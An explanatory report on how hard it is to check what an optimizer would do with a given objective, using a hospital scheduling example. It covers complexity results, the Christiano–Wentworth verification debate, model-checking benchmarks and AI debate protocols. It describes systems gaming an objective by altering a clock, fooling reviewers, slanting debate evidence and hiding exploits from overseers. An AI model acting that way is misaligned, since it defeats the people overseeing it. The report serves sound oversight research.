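A tester with an oracle would ask whether any string scores at least 4 (yes), 6 (yes), 7 (yes) and 8 (no), and then whether a bad string scores 7 (no). The best string is 110, which the designers accept. But the threshold check with *t* = 4 returns "yes", because 011 is bad and scores 4. If the formula were instead "not both the first and the second bit", the best string would be 101, which is bad, and the threshold check would still return "yes".

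Checking what a maximizer would do with this kind of objective amounts to asking whether the largest satisfying string ends in 1. Krentel (1988) stated in *The complexity of optimization problems* that this problem is complete for P^NP. Creignou, Pichler and Woltran (2017) wrote out a direct proof in *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* because Krentel's was spread over several lemmas about a new type of machine.

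### Why the last bit can be so hard

The proof replaces the oracle's answers with guesses, in such a way that the largest string contains only correct guesses. Suppose the hospital knows that it needs between five and eight nurses to cover a week, and wants to know whether the smallest sufficient number is even. A program with an oracle first asks whether six nurses are enough, then asks about five if they are and seven if they aren't. If the true minimum is six, the oracle answers yes and then no, and the program's verdict is yes because six is even. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no gives the record 101.

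Without the oracle, the program may write 1 for an answer only if it has found a roster that works. Otherwise it writes 0 and carries on as if the answer were no. If it fails to find a six-nurse roster, it writes 0 and moves on to seven nurses. It may then find a seven-nurse roster, conclude that seven is the minimum, and end with the record 010. If it fails again, it concludes that the minimum is eight and ends with 001. It can never produce a record that begins with 11, because no five-nurse roster exists.

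The largest of the three possible records is 101, the correct one. A wrong guess can only turn a 1 into a 0, so the largest record has the first answer right, then the second given the first, and so on to the verdict. *Unary negation* (2013) similarly explains that each answer in the largest satisfying string is "yes" whenever possible.

A standard translation then turns the rules for a valid record into a formula. The formula has many extra variables for the program's intermediate work, but its last variable still holds the program's answer. Every question that a fast program with an NP oracle can answer therefore becomes a question about the last bit of the largest satisfying string.

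Checking what a maximizer would do is, in a precise sense, as hard as finding the best option. *Price of Coupling in Multilevel Linear Programming* (2026) gives the complexity of both problems. Producing the largest satisfying string is complete for the functions that a quick program can compute with an NP oracle, and deciding the string's last bit is complete for P^NP, the corresponding class of yes-or-no problems. Suppose someone had a quick method for the maximizer check that worked on every objective. To find the best of a set of 100-bit options, she could start by asking whether the first bit of the best option is 1. That question is in P^NP, so she could translate it into a maximizer check on some other objective and answer it quickly. Doing the same for each of the other 99 bits would give her the whole option.

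The result concerns methods that work on every objective. For a particular objective, checking whether a maximizer would choose something its designers would reject can be far easier than finding the best option. For example, if the designers would accept every option, they would accept the maximizer's choice, even if nobody can work out what that choice is.

### Evidence and the choice of question

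A quick method for the threshold check would also make the other three quick, because it could replace the oracle. In that sense, the hard checks are equally hard. They differ in what a stronger searcher could prove to a weaker checker. A searcher that finds a bad option scoring above the threshold can prove it by showing the option. To prove that the best option is bad, the searcher must also prove that nothing scores higher, which is the coNP-complete half of the problem. If every "yes" to the maximizer check had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which few researchers believe.

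The difficulty also depends on how finely the objective distinguishes between options. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) compares two problems in which the question is whether the optimum is odd. For the cost of the cheapest salesman's tour, this question is complete for P^NP. For the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all directly linked to one another, it falls into a smaller class, because the size can't exceed the number of points and binary search can find it with only a few questions. *More complicated questions about maxima and minima, and some closures of NP* (1987), by the computer scientist Klaus Wagner, placed many such questions in classes below P^NP, including whether a maximum equals a given number. A hospital that rounded its waiting-time score to 100 levels could find the best achievable level with about seven questions. But rounding creates ties,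 so a bad schedule may share that level with good ones.

Designers can often avoid the maximizer check. A "no" from that check protects them only if the system really finds the maximum. In the three-bit example, an optimizer that always finds the maximum picks 110, but one that only tries strings beginning with 0 picks 011, which is bad. The hospital's managers already have an acceptable option, reordering the queue, which scores 75. They would do better to ask whether any bad option scores at least 75, which takes one question to an oracle. If none does, the best option is acceptable, and so is any option scoring at least 75 that a less thorough system chooses. The maximizer check is unavoidable only when bad options with decent scores exist, the designers cannot remove them, and they are relying on the system to choose something better.

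### How far these results reach

All of these are worst-case results. They show that no method is quick on every objective if P and NP differ, but they don't show how many of the objectives people actually write are hard to check. Satisfiability solvers handle many large formulas from engineering easily.

The number of options is a poor guide to how hard it is to check what a maximizer would do. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz describe a scheduling problem in which a machine has, for example, 50 hours and can do either one 50-hour job or any 50 of a hundred one-hour jobs, each with its own reward. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose the short jobs, but to find out whether the long job is the best choice, a tester only needs to add up the 50 largest rewards among the short jobs and compare the total with the reward for the long one.

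Structure can also help with the traveling salesman problem. When going directly between two cities never costs more than a detour, a quick method finds a tour that costs at most 50% more than the cheapest. If that method returns a tour costing 60, no tour costs less than 40, so a tester knows that a tour costing 44 is within 10% of the best. A later section covers objectives that allow much stronger certificates with little computation.

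*The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae* proves that when formulas may use only certain building blocks, the yes-or-no question about the best assignment either can be answered in polynomial time or is complete for P^NP, depending on the blocks.

The check can be hard even when the rules are simple. Suppose every rule at the hospital has the form "these two appointments can't both take place", a schedule scores one point for each appointment, and a schedule is bad if it includes one particular appointment. Finding a permitted schedule is trivial, since an empty one breaks no rules. But Creignou and colleagues prove that deciding whether some highest-scoring schedule is bad is complete for the class of problems that need only a few oracle questions, so it is still at least as hard as anything in NP.

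It is easy to check what a maximizer would do when the problem is small enough to write out in full. The managers can read down a table of four options. They can also check plans with many steps if there are few possible situations. Suppose the emergency department has 1,000 possible situations and the system chooses one of ten actions at each of 100 steps, so that there are 10¹⁰⁰ plans. Each action earns some points and leads to a known next situation. A program can work backwards from the last step, recording the highest total available from each situation, which takes about a million calculations. If it also keeps track of whether anything bad has happened yet, the work doubles, and the program can compare the highest-scoring bad plan with the highest-scoring acceptable one. This works because all plans that reach the same situation have the same future options.

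Checking gets harder when there are too many situations to list. A plan may then also have too many steps to write down, so even a single bad plan no longer serves as short evidence. Planning problems of this kind can be complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with limited memory but unlimited time, which contains all of P^NP. If the options are programs that may run forever, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever do something its designers would reject, for the same reason that none can tell whether it will ever stop.

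### *The Alignment Trap* and its claims of impossibility

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws a much larger conclusion from this kind of mathematics, arguing that making AI safe through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction. One of the five groups of theorems Yao offers in support concerns the difficulty of checking.

That theorem is correct. Yao takes a formula with *m* variables and builds a system that receives *m* bits as input and acts safely exactly when those bits make the formula true. The system is therefore safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, which makes deciding whether a system is perfectly safe coNP-complete. This standard argument is essentially the threshold check with inputs in place of options and no scores.

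Yao then extends the result to systems that may fail occasionally, and argues that it covers the one-in-a-billion failure rate that society would demand of powerful AI. The proof works only for tolerated failure rates below 2⁻ᵐ, because a formula that is false somewhere may be false for just one of its 2ᵐ assignments. One in a billion is below that limit only if the input has 29 bits or fewer. A computer that tests a billion inputs a second could try all of the at most 537 million possible inputs to such a system in about half a second. For longer inputs, the theorem does not apply to that failure rate, and three billion random inputs would have a 95% chance of exposing a system that fails more than once in a billion, as long as the test inputs resemble the ones it will receive in use.

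The paper's claim that safe systems are impossible to find is weaker still. Yao states that safe settings of a neural network have "measure zero", meaning that a random choice of settings would never hit one. But in a figure meant to support this, 186 of 50,000 randomly drawn simple systems (0.372%) met the safety standard. The proof shows that a small change to a network can reduce its margin of safety. But a network with margin to spare stays safe after a small enough change, so a region of settings around it is also safe. Even if safe systems were rare, that would not make them impossible to find. Programs that sort a list correctly are a tiny fraction of all programs, and programmers write them routinely. In another proof, Yao assumes a "known-safe policy" that always gives a safe default answer.

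Another theorem is supposed to show that checking the safety of a system with a hidden cryptographic trigger takes exponential effort. But in Yao's own construction, the trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so a tester who tried ten random inputs would miss it only about once in a thousand attempts.

Yao's best argument is a defence of worst-case reasoning. Engineers usually tolerate a method that is slow in rare cases, but a capable optimizer seeks out rare cases, so good average behaviour offers little assurance. This is a good reason not to judge an objective by random sampling alone, but it does not make the objective hard to check. Yao's optimizer looks for the worst option under one fixed objective, whereas the worst case in the coNP theorem is the hardest objective or system that anyone could give the checker. A waiting-time score does not become as hard to check as a satisfiability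 problem just because an optimizer hunts for loopholes in it. Designers can choose an objective that they are able to check. Yao allows for something similar, listing systems limited enough that verification stays feasible as one way forward.

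## The dispute over whether verification is easier than generation

Designers want to be able to check work that AI systems do better than people could. Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have argued for years about whether this is realistic. Optimists say that checking work (*verification*) is usually easier than producing it (*generation*), so weaker judges can direct stronger workers. Critics reply that this is true mainly of tasks where checking happens to be easy.

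### The optimists' argument

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human judgments, argues from everyday experience that verification is easier than generation. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. People can tell that a program is useful to them even if they could never have written it.

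Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that verification is easier than generation in his field too. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he proposed building a system just good enough to help develop better alignment techniques, rather than trying to solve the whole alignment problem at once. Those techniques would then help align the system's successors.

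1. Most useful work is easier to judge than to produce.
2. Alignment research is work of this kind.
3. Someone who can tell good work from bad can direct a stronger worker, by rejecting the bad work and training the worker on those judgments.
4. When the work becomes too difficult for people to judge alone, AI assistants can help them by pointing out flaws.

If all four are true, people can get good alignment research out of systems that are better at it than they are.

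Leike accepts that the first step has exceptions. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he notes that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He claims only that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research. He also doubts that people could examine alignment proposals unaided and never accept a bad one. He is more confident of the weaker claim that people with AI assistants are better at judging proposals than at producing them.

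In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds on Leike's plan. The first possible cause of failure he examines is the difficulty of evaluating the research, even when the AI systems are not working against people.

### Wentworth's reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth sees this dispute as the main difference between his views and Christiano's. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that most of his views on AI would resemble Christiano's if he assumed solutions were generally easy to verify.

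Wentworth traces the optimists' intuition that verification is easier than generation to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Some of these problems are probably hard to solve, which makes checking look easier than solving. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier than solving in general.

His counterexample uses computer programs that eventually stop, or *halt*. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. Knowing whether it halts requires knowing whether those axioms are consistent.

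Wentworth also gives everyday examples. A buyer can easily check that a chair is comfortable to sit on. But if it holds the neck at a slightly awkward angle, the pain may start hours later, and the buyer may never connect it with the chair. In another example, 100 workers each build one part of a product that fails. The worker who made a backup connector may be unable to find out, even afterwards, whether that part was at fault. Wentworth accepts that buyers usually get the qualities they can check. He suspects that everyday experience makes checking look easier than it is, because people tend to outsource jobs whose results they can check.

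Optimization makes this problem worse because choosing research proposals that look good to a reviewer also favours proposals that fool the reviewer, as a reply to Leike points out in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth supports this with a counting argument. If 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would persuade a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are sound, a system that picked a persuasive document at random would find a sound one about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

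Christiano answers that the same count applies to human authors, who nevertheless write sound proposals. This is a good objection to the counting argument, because neither people nor AI systems choose documents at random. It does not answer the point about fooling reviewers, because a system trained on their approval gets the same reward for a proposal that deceives them as for one that deserves approval.

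### Sending the work back

Christiano answers the halting example by saying that if he wanted a program that halts and received the one that searches for contradictions, he would ask for another. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but a checker only has to judge the program they are given. A program that counts to ten and stops, for example, clearly halts. The checker can also demand a proof with each program and reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

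This approach relies on the worker being able to produce something simple. People who write their own programs can stick to cases they understand, while someone checking a stranger's program has to handle whatever the stranger wrote. Rejecting obscure work gives the checker some of the author's advantage, but it also means rejecting some good work. If the hospital's managers refused every schedule they couldn't follow, they would lose some of the unusual schedules that made the system worth buying.

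A more difficult case is a program that looks simple but hides a flaw. Christiano accepts that such flaws may be hard to find, but says they are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out. He looked at results from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth replies that people would rarely notice flaws they can't recognize even with an explanation, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano responds by suggesting a search for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, someone can also confirm a flaw by carrying out the attack.

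Christiano's answer is convincing for software but less so where nobody can run a decisive test, as with a hospital schedule whose harm to patients appears months later and has several possible causes.

They also disagree about how much a checker needs to catch. Wentworth says reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. He argues that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty. For delegating work, he thinks a meaningful chance of catching each fault is enough. That standard is reasonable if workers lose more by getting caught than they gain by cheating, and if the damage can be repaired. It is a poor one for an objective that a system will pursue unsupervised, because a strong optimizer needs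 only one exploit that the testers missed.

### Judging an output and judging an objective

Most of the optimists' examples concern a single piece of work, such as a paper or a program. The hospital's managers are likewise judging a single output when they decide whether to accept next Tuesday's schedule. To judge the waiting-time score itself, they have to decide whether they would accept every high-scoring schedule that a strong system might choose. They will not have seen all of these schedules, so they have to think of the rest before they can judge them.

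If someone described the four options from the start of this report to the managers in plain terms, the managers would judge all four correctly, although they might never have thought of late registration or the altered clock themselves. If someone had instead asked them whether recorded waiting time was a good objective, they would probably have said yes. The optimists' first step is true of each option, but it does not help the managers judge the objective.

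Asking for another candidate also works less well. The managers could reject a complicated objective and ask for a simpler one, but the waiting-time score is already about as simple as an objective can be. A reader can often see everything a very short program will do, but can't tell from a short objective what the system can do to the numbers that go into it.

Christiano's point about confirming flaws does carry over. If an AI assistant reported that the scheduling system's account could change the clock, the IT department could confirm this in a few minutes. But confirming and repairing one flaw after another does not show the managers when none are left. A later section covers ways stronger systems might help with this, for example by debating each other.

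Cryptography has the same difficulty, because a good cipher has to withstand every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, was arguably a small job compared with the earlier work of learning which attacks a cipher must resist. Nobody has proved AES secure, so even experts trust it because many people have tried and failed to break it.

This distinction affects the second step of Leike's argument, because alignment research includes both kinds of work. Other researchers can check a proof or an experimental result. But judging a proposal for a new reward to train AI systems means judging what a system would do to earn that reward. Leike's principle could therefore hold for much of alignment research and still fail for such proposals.

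Instead of judging the objective, the managers could review each schedule before the system uses it. Their approval would then in effect become the objective, and a schedule that misled them would score as well as a good one. Replacing the managers with an automatic filter also has limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2026) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs can also be computationally infeasible.

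### Checking difficult mathematics

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested whether models are better at checking difficult mathematics than at doing it. They took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions step by step. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper justification or depended on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

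Each of the three models then graded the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, a model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the system it checks.

The comparison sets a low bar for checking, though. A model that approved every step would grade the same share of steps correctly as it had written correctly. Any model that flags more wrong steps than correct ones will therefore seem better at checking than at solving. The models were also grading their own work, so this result does not show how well a weak model can check a stronger one.

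Other results from the study are more relevant to that question and less encouraging. Pandit and colleagues had 29 models grade the steps. The table shows rates for three of the models, calculated from the paper's averages.

| Model doing the checking | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

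The weakest checkers approved almost everything. Llama graded about 61% of the steps correctly overall, only slightly better than the 58% it would have got by approving them all. Models that were better at solving difficult problems were generally better at checking solutions, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some ability to solve problems. Sonnet 4 made the errors that were easiest to catch and was poor at finding errors in the stronger models' solutions.

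The checkers did better with more time to reason. One OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, improved from 61 to 75 on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments barely helped a smaller model in the same family. A weak checker would probably gain more from one careful reading of a solution than from many quick ones.

Some of the errors that got past a checker were missing cases. In one solution, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Sonnet 4 left out one branch of a proof by cases. A model from ByteDance approved both steps, but the human graders rejected them.

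Checking an answer can also be easier than generating one and still be unreliable. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could generally recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. After further training on new answers to the same questions, the models gave the new answers when questioned, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them. Similarly, a model that had learned a revised registration rule might still approve schedules that followed the old rule.

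### Judging candidates and listing them

Testing an objective requires thinking of cases as well as judging them, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these two abilities separately in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. In one experiment, they gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged each word in turn or listed all the words that fitted the rule, without reasoning first. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and wrong or missing entries lowered them. The smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. Both scored lower at listing even though they could see all 15 words and did not have to think of candidates.

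Missing entries were also hard to spot in someone else's list. Chen and colleagues took lists of synonyms and either added two wrong words or removed two correct ones. A mid-sized Qwen model caught 86% of the added words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. The largest model restored 38%. However, on lists that needed no correction, it proposed more than five additions per list that were not in the reference dictionary. Some of those may have been real synonyms that the dictionary lacked.

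Chen and colleagues explain this asymmetry by noting that a reviewer can question any word on the list but can restore a missing word only by thinking of it. They argue that even a reviewer who judged every candidate perfectly could not confirm that a list was complete without other evidence, such as the number of entries it should have. The hospital's managers face the same problem with the altered clock.

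The researchers also had models write tests for 164 programming problems, which is closer to writing an objective. They ran the tests on 1,560 correct programs and 904 faulty ones. The largest Qwen model judged individual programs well, scoring 0.90, but its tests accepted only 42% of the correct programs while rejecting 97% of the faulty ones. In a separate audit of tests written by a smaller model, 70% of the sets ran properly but rejected the official solution, because the model had got the expected results wrong or invented requirements. Forgotten cases were not the main cause of failure.

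Models do not always show this weakness in listing. When Chen and colleagues asked three of the Qwen models to write the rule as a short program instead of listing the words, all three scored at least 0.98. With time to reason, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 improved from 0.67 to 0.98 at listing words, about level with its judging. On programming tests, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not help GPT-5.1. Reasoning closed the gap where a simple rule determined the right answers, but no simple rule picks out every schedule that the hospital's managers would reject.

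These experiments measured how well models list acceptable answers, where an omission causes good work to lose marks. An objective's tester lists unacceptable options, so an omission leaves an exploit in place. The result about writing rules suggests that designers should avoid relying on lists where they can. The hospital does this by starting the clock at the door instead of banning particular ways of delaying registration.

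## Using strong systems to help a weak checker

A reviewer who misses an exploit might learn of it from a stronger system, if there is some way to check what that system reports. Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s as *interactive proofs*. A powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weak *verifier* that a claim is true. The verifier should accept true claims and, whatever the prover does, almost always reject false ones.

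For example, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a friend claims that their colours differ. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would get 20 rounds right in a row about once in a million attempts. So after 20 right answers, the man can be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

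In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a quick verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. The claim that no bad option scores above some threshold is in that class. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem needs a precise mathematical definition of the task, so it doesn't apply if some step can be settled only by asking a person. The hospital's managers have this problem because they have no program that recognizes a bad schedule.

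### Two debaters and a judge

One way around this is to add a second prover that argues against the first. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, even when some steps depend on human judgment. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can establish.

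Suppose 20 yes-or-no settings define a schedule, so there are 1,048,576 schedules, and the managers want to know whether any bad one scores above 75. One debater, the defender, claims that none does, and the other, the challenger, disagrees. One setting determines whether the front desk registers patients at the door or only when a doctor is free. The defender splits its claim in two: no bad schedule scores above 75 among the 524,288 with registration at the door, and none does among the 524,288 with late registration. If the original claim is false, at least one of these smaller claims is false too.

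The challenger picks the late-registration half. The defender splits that half by another setting, and the challenger picks again. After 20 choices, one schedule is left. A program computes its score, 100, and the managers reject the schedule, so the challenger wins. The managers have judged only one of about a million schedules. If the defender's claim had been true, the challenger could not have reached a schedule that refuted it.

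The challenger at the hospital could have saved time by naming the bad schedule at the start. Halving is more useful for claims that no single example refutes, such as a claim that exactly 312 schedules are bad. Irving and colleagues use the same method to check a count of prime numbers.

A debate can also settle whether the highest-scoring option is bad, even though no short evidence is known for either answer. One debater names a bad option and claims that nothing scores higher, and the other wins by naming something that does. The judge only has to compare the two scores and check whether the first debater's option is bad.

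Irving and colleagues ran a small test of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that identified the digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels of an image. Two debaters that could see the whole image then argued for different digits by revealing six pixels between them, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This shows that a judge can learn an answer from debaters that already have it, but someone testing an objective may be looking for an exploit that neither debater has found.

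### Obfuscated arguments

The challenger at the hospital always knew which half to pick. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which can arise when the challenger doesn't know. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes it, debaters defending a wrong answer built long, complicated chains of argument, and their honest opponents could find no short rebuttal.

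Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain obfuscation with an example about prime numbers. A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but no known quick method finds its factors. A dishonest defender claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains one. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. The challenger can't show which one without finding a factor, so it has to guess, and over many rounds of splitting it will almost certainly guess wrong at least once.

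The claim "no factor in this range" has the same form as "no bad schedule in this block". A challenger may have good reason to suspect an exploit, perhaps because other hospitals with similar targets had one, and still lose because it can't locate it.

### Protocols that deal with obfuscation

*Doubly-efficient debate*, the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, makes the defender write out its whole argument in steps that a careful person could check. The challenger points to a faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. An honest debater with realistic computing power can win even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The protocol covers any question whose answer people could verify by reviewing a written argument at great length.

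This method works for some objectives. If the emergency department has only 1,000 possible situations, the defender can write out the roughly two million results needed to find the highest-scoring bad plan. The challenger repeats the calculation and points to the first wrong result. But for objectives in general, nobody knows of an argument that is always much shorter than going through every schedule.

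*Prover-estimator debate* (June 2025) tries to avoid writing everything out. Suppose the defender splits the schedules into ten blocks, one of which contains an exploit, and neither debater knows which. The challenger no longer has to pick one and instead estimates that each block has a 90% chance of being clean. The defender must then choose a block and say whether 90% is too high or too low, and its reward depends on how wrong the estimate was. It will usually choose a clean block, where the estimate was only ten percentage points too low, so it gains little by hiding the flaw.

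Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any defender there is a challenger that can hold it to small gains on average while using little more computing power. The proof constructs this challenger from the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so designers would have to rely on training to find it. An honest defender wins only if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims rarely change the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are right. The original version's definition of stability led to an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

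*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the estimates with random checks. The defender splits its claim into parts and answers each one. The challenger then either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, or picks a part at random for further debate. The table shows how much sensitivity matters when a claim has 99 parts and the challenger checks one of the parts the claim depends on.

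| The defender's claim | Least number of errors if it is false | Chance that one check finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies support a drug, because 66 of 99 do | 17 among the 66 | at least 26% |
| Most studies support a drug, because 50 of 99 do | 1 among the 50 | at least 2% |
| No bad schedule exists, because all 99 blocks are clean | 1 among the 99 | at least 1% |

The protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for every question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if asking people is the only way to learn what they would judge.

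This is a problem for testers because the claim that no exploit exists is the most sensitive kind, true only if every part of it is true. If a debate halves the million schedules 20 times and the challenger picks a half at random each time, it reaches a lone exploit on average once in 1,048,576 debates, so debating takes no less work than checking every schedule. The limit does not apply to a challenger that already knows where the exploit is. It also concerns one particular way of splitting the claim, so an objective with helpful structure may allow a better argument.

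Other researchers have tried to do without the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi, in *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Their protocols use a single prover and work if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments, or if a simple kind of formula describes those judgments. They cite a proof that no such protocol can cover every computation. A claim that no exploit exists fails the first condition, because one wrong judgment overturns it. The hospital fails the second, because it has no formula for what its managers would reject. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (October 2026) proves that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a single-prover argument with the same guarantees, which suggests that such an opponent mainly saves the judge work.

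A correct verdict may not be enough either. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debater that truthfully argues that a bridge is unsafe but picks evidence hinting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. They prove that in a form of doubly-efficient debate, a debater can slant many reports slightly and convey a lot of extra information without hurting its chance of winning. Their fix lets the opponent challenge a slant that persists over many rounds. An honest defender then still wins at least 60% of the time, while a defender with a large enough persistent slant wins less than 1%. The fix covers only this kind of slant and requires more work from the judge. At the hospital, a challenger could truthfully expose late registration while steering the managers towards a repair that leaves the clock open to tampering.

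### Testing beforehand and judging proposals as they arrive

All of these protocols need capable systems that are present and competing. If the hospital tests its objective before the target optimizer exists, both debaters are surrogates. If neither knows that the system's account can change the clock, the challenger can't raise the problem. The defender then wins without lying, and the managers see no flaw, though the test was limited by what the two surrogates knew between them.

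Irving and colleagues require debaters of similar strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. They suggest using two copies of the same model, which makes the debaters equal to each other but not to a system that nobody has built yet. Prover-estimator debate offers a different kind of protection, since a cautious challenger can refuse to accept that every block is clean. But it would also refuse if the objective were sound, so the managers would learn nothing from the refusal.

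Judging a strong system's proposals as they arrive is easier. Suppose the target optimizer exists and proposes a schedule for next Tuesday, and a second copy of it is rewarded for finding faults. If the schedule includes a command that changes the clock, the copy should be about as able as the proposer to work out what the command does. It points the command out, and the IT department confirms the problem. Nobody has to search a million other schedules, because the debate concerns only this one. Doubly-efficient debate suits this case. The proposer can write out why the schedule is safe, and if the argument contains a faulty step, even a weaker challenger may find it.

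The results therefore support judging proposals as they arrive much more than testing an objective beforehand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) reports that human and AI judges were less accurate with a single adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time, than with two debaters arguing for opposing answers. For the common situation in which a person has only one model's answer, it proposes a protocol where the person accepts the answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

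Irving and colleagues envisage one debate per action, but the managers can't judge a debate about everything a scheduling system does all day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using human judges only during training, then trusting the proposer's output unless its opponent objects. The hospital would then depend on training having produced an opponent that reliably objects to bad output. Irving and colleagues worry that two debaters might both become honest and forget how to expose lies, so that one could start lying again without being caught. They also warn that a strong enough system might hack the debate so that both sides win.

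A middle course is to have two copies of the target optimizer debate the waiting-time score itself, after the optimizer exists but before it starts work. Both copies would have full information about what its account can do. The system would probably miss any exploit that neither copy could find, at least until it gained new tools or more time to search. But a clean result would be reliable only if the challenger reported what it found, and a system that wanted to use an exploit later would have a reason to hide it in both roles.

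## Exploits outside the tester's model of the environment

Honest debaters, like other testers, can report only exploits that use actions they know about. Testers work from an *environment model*, a description of which actions exist and what they do. It may be a simulator, a list from the IT department or a nurse's idea of how her department works.

An *out-of-model exploit* uses an action or effect that the tester's environment model does not contain. No amount of search inside the model will find it, because the search either never tries the exploit or predicts an ordinary score for it. More time or a better search can, however, find an exploit that the model contains but the search missed. Once an exploit is found, testers can tell which kind it is by running it in their model. If the model predicts the high score, the search was too short or badly aimed; otherwise, the model was wrong.

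If the nurse's model includes registration times, it predicts that registering a patient late will produce a recorded wait of zero. But she can't enter the altered clock into the model.

A model may also include the right action but predict its effect incorrectly. Suppose an improved model includes every command the system can send to the records software, but describes the recorded times as read-only. A program searching this model tries the command that changes the clock, and the model predicts that the score will stay at 75. The program reports that it tested every command and found no exploit. This is more misleading than a clean result from the nurse, because changing the clock now counts as something that has been tested.

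### Circuits that used more than their designers described

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a search program to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The program was given a 100-cell corner of a chip that software can rewire, and a string of 1,800 bits set the wiring. It started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, and scored it by how much the output voltage differed between the two tones. It then made new strings by combining and slightly changing the better ones.

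The circuit had no clock or external timing components, and its cells react about 100,000 times faster than the tones it had to distinguish oscillate. Many people thought the task would be impossible. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly.

Thompson then held cells' outputs constant to find which cells the circuit needed. It needed only 32 of the 100. Some of those 32 had no path to the output through wires and other cells. One had an output that went nowhere, yet holding that output constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

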